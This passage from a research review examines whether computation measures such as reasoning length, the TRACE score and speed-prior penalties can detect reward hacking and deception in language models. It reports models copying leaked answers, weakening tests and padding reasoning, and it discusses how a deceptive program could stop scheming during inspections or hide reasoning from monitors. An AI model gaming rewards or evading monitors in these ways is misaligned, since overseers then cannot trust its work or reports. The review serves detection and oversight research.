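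A comparison of standard and hard versions of the same steps is more convincing. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. A typical successful honest run took 12 tool calls (commands to the computer) on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these four:

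| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different rates.

A task's difficulty can hide an exploit as well as make honest work look like one. In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. An o3 agent found a folder that already listed the answers and copied them in two calls. Suppose an exploit on a harder task takes 12 calls, where an honest run takes 23. The exploit saves nearly half the work, but 12 calls is typical of an honest run on a standard task, so an evaluator who pooled hard and standard tasks would see nothing unusual.

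The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the task. If a detector that catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of other runs flagged an o3 run, the chance of an exploit would be about 52% on a standard task and 66% on a hard one.

Other tests found more hacking on harder or larger tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), a measure of reward-hacking severity in programming projects rose with program length. Among the worst tenth of cases, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

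In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested language models on logic puzzles with 20 levels of complexity. They counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also varied the reasoning effort setting of GPT-5 mini, which took no shortcuts at the low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Here more computation went with more shortcuts, and difficulty can't explain the increase because the puzzles stayed the same.

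A harder task can also lead to less hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less hacking on a set of hard programming problems than on an easier set, and suggests that the hacks were also harder to carry out. So a harder task leads to more hacking mainly when it makes the honest work harder without making the exploit harder too.

### An earlier version of the model

TRACE uses the model's average score before reinforcement learning as its threshold. This is risky because roughly half of ordinary responses exceed the average. It works only if honest responses score well below that average after training, which is plausible when the trained model solves harder problems and needs more of its reasoning to solve them.

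Suppose a fifth of the earlier model's responses are already hacked and average 0.90, while its honest responses average 0.30. The baseline is then 0.42, so a hacked response that scores 0.40 will pass. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using a percentile of the earlier scores instead, or a mixture of versions from different stages of training.

A percentile cutoff would make the false alarm rate easier to control. About 5% of honest responses would exceed the 95th percentile if honest behaviour hadn't changed. But in the example, the top fifth of the earlier scores comes from hacking, so the 95th percentile would be around 0.90 or higher and the detector would miss even more hacking.

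### Overthinking

Training can also change how a model writes when it behaves well. Wang and colleagues warn that overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning after it has found the answer, can inflate the TRACE score. The score is higher when the model needs a smaller share of its chain of reasoning to reach the answer, and extra text at the end makes that share smaller.

Suppose a model always needs 300 tokens of reasoning to reach the right answer. It gets no reward if it is forced to answer before that point, and always gets the reward if it is forced to answer after it.

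| Length of the chain | Share needed | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1,200 tokens | 25% | 0.75 |

The model does the same work to reach the answer in both cases, but 900 tokens of needless checking triple its score. An evaluator looking for extra computation would also suspect this response, because it is three times as long. Overthinking can therefore get a response flagged both for too much computation and for too little.

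For future work, Wang and colleagues propose giving the trained model and its earlier version the same questions, all without loopholes. Any rise in the average score would show how much overthinking has inflated it. If the average rose from 0.40 to 0.55, for instance, the evaluator could raise the threshold by 0.15.

The correction would have to use questions of the right difficulty. Models tend to overthink easy problems most, so an easy set would exaggerate the inflation on hard problems and raise the threshold too far. An undetected loophole in the set would have the same effect, because the evaluator would mistake hacking for overthinking. Alternatively, the evaluator could use the number of tokens the model needs instead of the share. This number is 300 in both rows of the table, and text written after the answer can't change it. But it would still vary with difficulty and with how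 wordy the model is before it finds the answer.

### Clean problems of similar difficulty

An evaluator could also compare a suspect response with responses to equally hard problems that have no loophole. Evaluators usually measure difficulty by how often the model solves a problem, but exploits raise that rate. Suppose a model can solve a problem without cheating 20% of the time, but gets it right 90% of the time by copying a leaked answer. An evaluator who relied on the success rate would match it with easy problems, where early answers are normal, and the hack would look ordinary. Exploits don't affect human solution times, but someone has to collect them.

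Problems of equal difficulty can differ in how easy they are to exploit. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the model Qwen3-8B. In one part of their test data, three problems accounted for 80% of the successful exploits. One text classifier scored a successful exploit higher than a run without one about 93% of the time when the two could come from any problem, but only 74% of the time on average when both came from the same problem. The two figures weight the problems differently, but part of the classifier's apparent skill probably came from recognising the problems that agents often exploited.

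A detector based on computation could make the same mistake. If the exploitable problems happened to be short, it would seem to detect hacking when it was only detecting short problems.

### The same problem without the loophole

Using the same problem for the baseline removes this difficulty. *Self-Commitment Latency* compared a small model's responses to 50 primary-school word problems, with and without a hint that gave the answer. It measured how much of the chain of thought the model needed before at least four of five forced answers matched its final one. The median was 3% with the hint and 73% without it, and the model needed more of the chain without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. The difference was even clearer in the 40 pairs where both answers were right, so wrong answers didn't cause it.

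Some pairs were uninformative. On easy problems, the model sometimes committed to an answer early with or without the hint. In four cases it gave a wrong answer despite the hint, and those responses tended to look honest. The hint also stayed in the prompt during the test. *Self-Commitment Latency* recommends treating early commitment as a reason for suspicion, not as proof.

This approach requires the evaluator to suspect a particular loophole, and removing that loophole may change the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is some evidence that the change can be small. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code, randomised intermediate outputs and checked each step more strictly. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). An evaluator could run the same task with and without these protections and compare the computation,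 knowing that the protected version isn't much harder.

Sometimes the evaluator can alter the problem instead. Helff and colleagues used puzzles that describe trains and ask for a rule separating those going east from those going west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A model could cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name, which passes if the checker tests the answer only on those trains. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. Only a real rule passes this second check, because a list would still contain the old names.

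This test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning or measurements of its computation, but the tester has to know which features of a problem can change without affecting a genuine solution. It is easy to see that the names in a logic puzzle can change, but much harder to identify such features in a large software project.

Computation could still help decide where to run such a test. In the opening example, the detector with 10% false alarms flagged 1,070 of 10,000 responses. Running a laborious test on only those would take about a ninth of the work of testing every response and would find 80 of the 100 hacks. Most of these alarms are false, but that matters less if an alarm only leads to a second check.

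### Repeated attempts

An evaluator who has no clean version of a problem can run the model on it many times and look for attempts that differ from the rest. Comparing attempts seems to help detectors that read them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, GPT-5.2 detected 45% of reward hacks when it saw each run alone and 63% when it saw runs in groups. Performance also depended on the proportion of honest runs in the group.

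A group with no honest runs gives a misleading baseline, because hacking is then the normal behaviour. For example, in one setting in the data from Jiang and colleagues, every recorded attempt at four of the 125 test problems took a shortcut. This is probably an extreme case, because the prompt said that hard-coded answers would count as success. But a model that had thoroughly learned an exploit could behave the same way without that encouragement.

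Each attempt should also start without memory of the others. The models that Roth and colleagues tested tended to repeat a hack they remembered, so ten games played in a row are much less informative than ten that each start fresh.

### Detectors that read internal states

Another approach is to look for signs of hacking in the numbers a model computes as it writes, as Jiang and colleagues did with their detector, HackTrace. Their agents had up to three turns to write a program that passed a set of tests, which they could edit in some runs but not in others. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the finished files and labelled shortcuts such as weakened tests or hard-coded answers, while a simple rule labelled the rest.

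Jiang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from the agent's internal states. The best one gives each token a score from the states at two layers of the network, then averages the eight highest scores. A few suspicious tokens can therefore trigger an alarm in a long run. The full version of HackTrace adds other summaries of the internal states and simple features of the finished files. The table shows how often each version ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem:

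| Evidence | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Finished files | 98.5% |
| Internal states, best single classifier | 98.7% |
| Both, in the full version | 99.7% |

HackTrace learns to recognise shortcuts from labelled examples rather than measuring effort. Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out difficulty as the explanation for its success. But nearly all of these shortcuts were detectable from the finished files alone. The labels also came from the files, so the results don't show whether HackTrace would detect a copied answer presented with a plausible derivation.

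The main data came from prompts that told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Jiang and colleagues also tried less permissive prompts, and these results give a real version of the base-rate calculation. The figures below are for the best single classifier, and the last column is calculated from the others:

| | Tests protected | Tests editable |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut | 0.9% | 19.5% |
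| Shortcuts caught | 73% | 82% |
| Honest runs flagged | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Chance that a flagged run took a shortcut | Roughly 87% | About 87% |

The alarms were about equally reliable in the two settings, but only because the false alarm rate was far lower with protected tests, where shortcuts were rare. If the detector had flagged 3% of the honest runs in that setting, only about 18% of its alarms there would have been right. The setting had just 37 shortcuts, so its figures are approximate.

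*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its detector on a model taught to hack and a control version. Jiang and colleagues point out that the detector's training labels record which version wrote a response, not what the response did, so the detector might partly learn to tell the two models apart. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts. The pattern was stronger in hacked runs than in honest runs, whether those succeeded or failed. The comparison with failed runs is useful because a model that fails honestly has often met a problem too hard for it.

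An effort measure such as TRACE needs no labelled examples of hacking, so it might detect a kind of exploit that no training set includes. It also targets responses that look honest, which the labels in HackTrace would tend to miss. HackTrace detects failed exploits, whereas TRACE considers only responses that earned a reward. HackTrace can also raise an alarm before the agent finishes writing. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the two, so it isn't clear how often one would catch what the other misses. A fair comparison would use the same problems for both and include exploits that leave no sign in the finished files.

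### When computation is good evidence

Both unusually high and unusually low computation are more convincing under these conditions:

- The evaluator compares runs of the same model, at the same settings, on the same problem. If that is impossible, the problems should be of similar difficulty, measured without counting exploits as successes.
- Someone has checked the baseline runs for misbehaviour by another method, and has measured how often honest runs trigger the alarm.
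- False alarms are rare compared with the misbehaviour. If 1% of responses are hacked and the detector catches 80% of them, it must flag fewer than about 0.8% of honest responses before an alarm is more likely right than wrong.
- Repeated alarms don't share an innocent cause. Ten long responses to one hard problem are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Missing computation is good evidence of misbehaviour when a model earns the reward before it could have done the work. The evaluator needs to know that the model can't normally solve the problem without written reasoning, and that the answer it is forced to give early is too short for it to work out the solution while writing. The evidence is stronger if the early success disappears when the evaluator removes the suspected loophole.

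Extra computation is harder to interpret, because an honest program may just be inefficient. Average length doubled when some models were told to lie, but the length of a single response is still weak evidence of lying if honest responses vary threefold. Detecting smaller differences takes many runs. If a hidden check added 200 tokens to a 5,000-token task and lengths typically varied by 30%, the evaluator would need about 450 runs of the suspect program and 450 of an honest one for the difference to be twice its standard error. The evaluator would also need reason to think that the extra tokens weren't helping with the task, such as evidence that the program did just as well without them.

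## What happens when training penalises or rewards computation

A deceptive program's extra computation may be too small for an evaluator to notice, but developers could still try to train it away by penalising computation. To detect it, an evaluator needs a baseline and must judge whether a particular run departs from it. A penalty requires neither, because it lowers the reward of whichever program computes more, and the effect of a small difference may add up over many training steps. But it also penalises the computation used for honest work, so a badly chosen penalty reduces performance, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation.

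*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers both measuring computation to detect deception and penalising it during training. For detection, it sketches a system that counts a deployed model's operations and occasionally gives the model a simple task whose fastest solution the developers already know. A deceptive program might track its operator's circumstances while it works. Because these change, its operation count would vary between inspections, while an honest program's would stay the same. The review notes that a program that can recognise an inspection can stop scheming until the inspection ends. Developers who inspected constantly could use the model only on tasks they had already solved. A training penalty has a similar weakness because it no longer applies once the program is deployed.

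### Ways to penalise computation

Nobody can carry out computational annealing on a large network, so Colognese suggested practical substitutes in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* He expected developers to work on such methods anyway, because computation costs money. The last three methods below are recent ways to make reasoning models cheaper to run. The right-hand column gives the speed prior that each method approximates.

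| Method | What training restricts or penalises | Speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the network | Number of parameters | Maximum |
| Gradually adding passes | Passes allowed on every task | Maximum |
| Learning when to stop | Average passes per task | Average-case |
| Early exits | Average layers per task | Average-case |
| Token limit | Tokens allowed on any task | Maximum |
| Target length | Distance from a requested length | Neither |
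| Relative length penalty | Length compared with other answers to the same problem | Roughly average-case |

The first method trains a small network, then trains slightly larger ones until one performs well enough. Colognese dismisses this because training again after every increase in size would take far too much compute.

Adding passes takes fewer resources. The network's output becomes input to the next pass, so the network can use it as a scratchpad. Training starts with a few passes per task and adds more until the network performs well. As in computational annealing, the number of passes has to increase in small steps. A smaller network allows finer steps, but it may be unable to learn the task with any number of passes.

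*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* recommends the same procedure. The limit on passes is meant to exclude the simple deceptive program, which has to work out what training rewards. The fast deceptive program might fit within the limit, so the simplicity prior is meant to exclude that one.

Under either version, a program that finishes an easy task early can use the remaining passes for something else. Colognese therefore suggests training a second model to predict how many passes each task needs, or penalising the average number of passes. He compares this to PonderNet, a 2021 design from DeepMind in which a network learns when to stop. A reader of the April 2022 essay described an older design of this kind. After each pass, the network gives a probability of stopping. If λₙ is the chance of stopping at pass n after getting that far, the chance of stopping at exactly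 that pass is

pₙ = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)λₙ

If the chances of stopping at the three passes are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the passes have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average number of passes is 1.75. The network's answer is the sum of its outputs at each pass, multiplied by these weights. The essay's defender objected that later passes could produce larger outputs to cancel their small weights. The weighting alone might therefore not favour speed, so the average number of passes needs its own penalty.

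A deceptive program might also manipulate the second model into allowing more passes than a task needs. Colognese suggests training that model separately to prevent this. The 2022 review adds that if the number of allowed passes kept growing, developers should notice it in their training statistics, or at least in their cloud bills.

Early exits work within a single pass. Developers attach an output layer to some of the intermediate layers and penalise answers that come from later ones, so an easy task might use 12 of a network's 40 layers and a hard task all 40. This allows much finer steps than adding whole passes. A penalty that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong stops the network from doing necessary work. A deceptive program could keep its extra layers by leaving a crucial detail until last, so that every early answer is wrong. According to the review, the deception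 might fit in the early layers anyway.

### Penalties on reasoning length

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the three length-based methods. The first, ThinkPrune, cuts off every response at a fixed limit during training and rewards it if the remaining text contains the right answer. It puts no pressure on responses already within the limit to become shorter.

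The second, L1, asks for a particular length in the prompt. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

c − α × |requested length − actual length|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A response loses reward for being too short as well as too long, so L1 makes reasoning shorter only when the requested lengths are short.

The third method compares several responses to the same problem. It gives each one a length score of

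λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. Training multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

These differences matter for deception. Take the earlier example of an honest response of 5,000 tokens and another that spends 200 more on a hidden check:

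| Length rule | Honest response | Response with the hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | No penalty | No penalty |
| Requested length of 5,200 tokens | Penalty for missing 200 tokens | No penalty |
| Relative penalty, other responses from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | Length score of 0.25 | Length score of 0.20 |

The limit does not penalise the check, and the requested length happens to reward it. Only the relative penalty consistently favours the honest response, but the advantage is small compared with ordinary variation in length. An honest response that ran 300 tokens longer than usual would score worse than the one with the check. None of these penalties would affect a check that fits inside an ordinary pass and adds no tokens.

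### The maze tasks

The maze tasks in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* illustrate how a preference for speed might separate honest programs from deceptive ones. The program has to find its way through a maze that also contains three fire escapes, each leading to a straight tunnel. Taking a fire escape is simple because the program only has to walk straight ahead, but it is slow because the tunnel is always longer than the correct route through the maze.

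The review describes three hypothetical programs trained to solve a maze without using the fire escapes. The first understands what fire escapes are for and avoids them even when the sign is in another language. The second has learned to avoid red doors marked "exit", so it will wrongly use a yellow door or a red one marked "fire". The third is deceptive and solves the maze properly in training, but once deployed, it takes the fire escapes or ignores the maze.

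Training would penalise the distance left to the exit, the length of any tunnel the program takes and the number of steps. A correct route of 20 steps would receive a penalty of 20. If the program instead walked five steps and then took a 35-step tunnel, the penalty would be at least 40.

But the deceptive program doesn't take the tunnels during training, so it takes the same 20 steps as an honest one and receives the same penalty. The review treats steps through the maze and steps of computation as interchangeable to build intuition. A real test would have to separate them, since a program could scheme at length before choosing a short route.

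The mazes were also meant to help with Hubinger's problem of a fast search that finds a slow policy. The program would train on a mixture of whole mazes and mazes with the first part of the solution already drawn in. It might learn quick methods for the remaining parts and then combine them on a whole maze, instead of searching for a new method. The review gives several reasons this might fail. The program could use its quick methods on the partial mazes and still search on the whole ones, or it could memorise the pieces. Some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, don't divide into pieces. The biggest problem is that the program may face an unfamiliar task for which it has no quick method.

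The review calls this a failed approach and doesn't report training any model on the mazes. No later experiment with them has turned up.

### The cost to performance

A strong enough preference for speed leads to memorised answers, but a weaker one could also damage generalisation. One of Hubinger's examples in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is a program that has to repeat a step until a task is done. It could save time by having the step written out as many times as training ever required, without checking whether more repetitions are needed, but it would then fail on any task that needed more.

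Hubinger's empirical objection is based on double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its performance on new examples first improves, then gets worse, then improves again. Performance is worst when the network is just large enough to fit all its training examples, which is called the interpolation threshold. Larger networks do more arithmetic, so a speed prior, which favours the fastest network that fits the training data, would select the smallest one that fits. That network is exactly at the threshold, so its size is one of the worst for performance on new examples.

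One reader replied that double descent experiments usually vary a network's width but not its depth. A wider network does more arithmetic, but much of it happens in parallel, so the running time barely changes. On this view, the experiments reveal little about speed.

Hubinger offers a similar reply himself. Developers could penalise depth instead of total size, and networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. He acknowledges that this would rule out about half of the possible speed priors, because depth corresponds to the maximum number of steps rather than the average. A depth penalty is the version of the speed prior that best avoids double descent, but it is also one of the least useful against misbehaviour. Colognese's argument for preventing deception needs the average-case prior, and Colognese also warns that a penalty on serial computation could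 miss a deceptive process that runs in parallel with the task.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* replies instead that a moderate preference for speed would be enough. Developers already have to ration computation. With a budget of 1.2 million passes, they can train on 300,000 tasks at four passes each, but only 200,000 at six. The essay suggests that some pressure towards speed barely hurts performance and leaves room for more training. In the discussion below it, the essay's defender gave the example of Go, where a program with good rules of thumb will play much better in a limited time than one that reasons everything from scratch, even though those rules are a step towards memorisation.

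Current methods for shortening reasoning support part of this reply. They don't change the network's size, so double descent doesn't directly apply to them. Hassid and colleagues' model did slightly better after training on short solutions than on random ones, which suggests that moderate pressure needn't reduce accuracy. But that may be because models write so much they don't need. A penalty could remove thousands of tokens of repeated checking and leave a brief deceptive calculation intact. The essay's argument depends on a preference weak enough to preserve performance and strong enough to prevent deception, and these results are evidence only about the first condition.

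### What shorter reasoning does to monitoring

Shortening a chain of thought could also remove information that a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used the three length-based methods and tested L1 at three requested lengths, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

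They first measured faithfulness, by which they mean how well a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other language models saw the trained model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without the chain of thought and then with it. If their accuracy was a₀ without the chain and a₁ with it, the faithfulness score is

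(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, if the chain raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, it provides 30% of the possible improvement. The questions were mostly predictions about people, such as whether a patient had diabetes.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but not in all of them:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
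| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, relative penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, relative penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune also shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and that of Olmo3-7B by 29% without reducing faithfulness.

The trained models more often gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, which makes them hard to predict however good their explanations are. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length, so missing information wasn't the main cause of the losses in faithfulness.

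The diabetes questions are the clearest example. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a requested length of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for diabetic levels, about half for borderline levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its chains of thought still presented a borderline glucose level as the main risk factor, although its answers no longer reliably followed that level.

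This resembles the poor generalisation that critics of speed priors expect, since models trained on mathematics became erratic on medical questions. But on a set of questions about bank marketing, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%. The baselines are also the models before any of this training, so the mathematics problems themselves may have caused some of the changes.

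In a second test, which was closer to looking for misbehaviour, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt, such as a user's political leanings or a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had changed the answer. The shorter chains mostly remained as useful for this, although very heavy compression could make them worse. The effect depended on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk rather than on its final length.

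A likely reason is that admitting a cue's influence may take only one sentence. By the same logic, a length penalty could still allow a short piece of misbehaviour.

### Penalties and shortcuts

A length penalty could increase reward hacking, because an exploit often takes fewer tokens than honest work. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists the incentive to take shortcuts among the main arguments against speed priors. Suppose honest work earns the reward on 90% of attempts and takes 5,000 tokens, while an exploit earns it on 80% and takes 500. The penalty in this example is 0.05 for every thousand tokens:

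| | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Exploit | 0.80 | 0.775 |

The penalty switches training from favouring honest work to favouring the exploit, and any penalty above about 0.022 per thousand tokens would do the same. The penalty would discourage a laborious exploit, though, because one that took 12,000 tokens would lose 0.6 of its reward.

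The relative penalty could be especially risky on easy problems. Suppose the scorer accepts all eight answers in a group, of which seven are honest and take 5,000 tokens each and one is an exploit that takes 500. Without the penalty, GRPO would favour none of them, because they all earn the same reward. The relative penalty favours the exploit by giving it a length score of 0.5 and each honest answer −0.5. Lyu and colleagues found that their model learned exploits less readily on easy problems than on hard ones, and a length penalty might reduce that difference.

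We don't know whether this happens in practice. We found no published experiment that compares how often models hack with and without a length penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used cues that could bias an answer, but those cues weren't loopholes in the scoring. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same loophole, and penalise length in only one of them.

A control run with the same faulty reward but no length penalty would matter for monitoring as well. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, models trained with faulty rewards and no penalty on reasoning length learned to exploit those rewards, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacked responses on average. Without the control, researchers could blame the length penalty for hidden hacking that the faulty reward would have caused anyway.

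A penalty on computation might make some hacking easier to detect. In the TRACE experiments, models that copied an answer still wrote long derivations, partly because the extra text wasn't penalised. If it were, they might drop the derivation, and the shortcut would then be detectable from the token count.

### Rewarding more computation

A model can write more without doing more useful work. This matters because a developer might reward longer reasoning if too little computation is a sign of hacking. Yeo and colleagues reported in February 2025 that models rewarded for length padded their reasoning with repetition. In *Chart-RVR*, an October 2025 study of models that answer questions about charts, the models padded theirs with blank lines.

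In one task in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the prompt set a word limit for the answer, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. All three models learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes writing three times as much as it allowed. Their chains of thought were still mainly about how to stay within it.

Padding would also inflate the TRACE scores of honest responses, as overthinking does. If developers rewarded the deep-thinking ratio instead, a model could raise it by writing more numbers, whether or not they helped, because the model's predictions for numbers tend to settle in late layers.

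### Training against a detector

Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its misbehaviour, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. Wang and colleagues expect that training against their TRACE score would have the same effect, but they didn't test this. A penalty on computation would limit some kinds of concealment. For example, the 2022 review concluded that a deceptive program using known methods to encrypt its own reasoning would need more than a hundred times as much computation, which even a moderate speed prior should rule out. But a program under a length penalty could do the same reasoning inside its ordinary forward passes and leave it out of the text, which takes much less computation than encryption. This would lower its token count and leave a monitor with less to read, though a long plan wouldn't fit in those passes.

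Developers who penalise computation should keep at least one test of misbehaviour out of the training objective. Otherwise, when the token count falls, they may not be able to tell whether the misbehaviour has stopped or only disappeared from the text.
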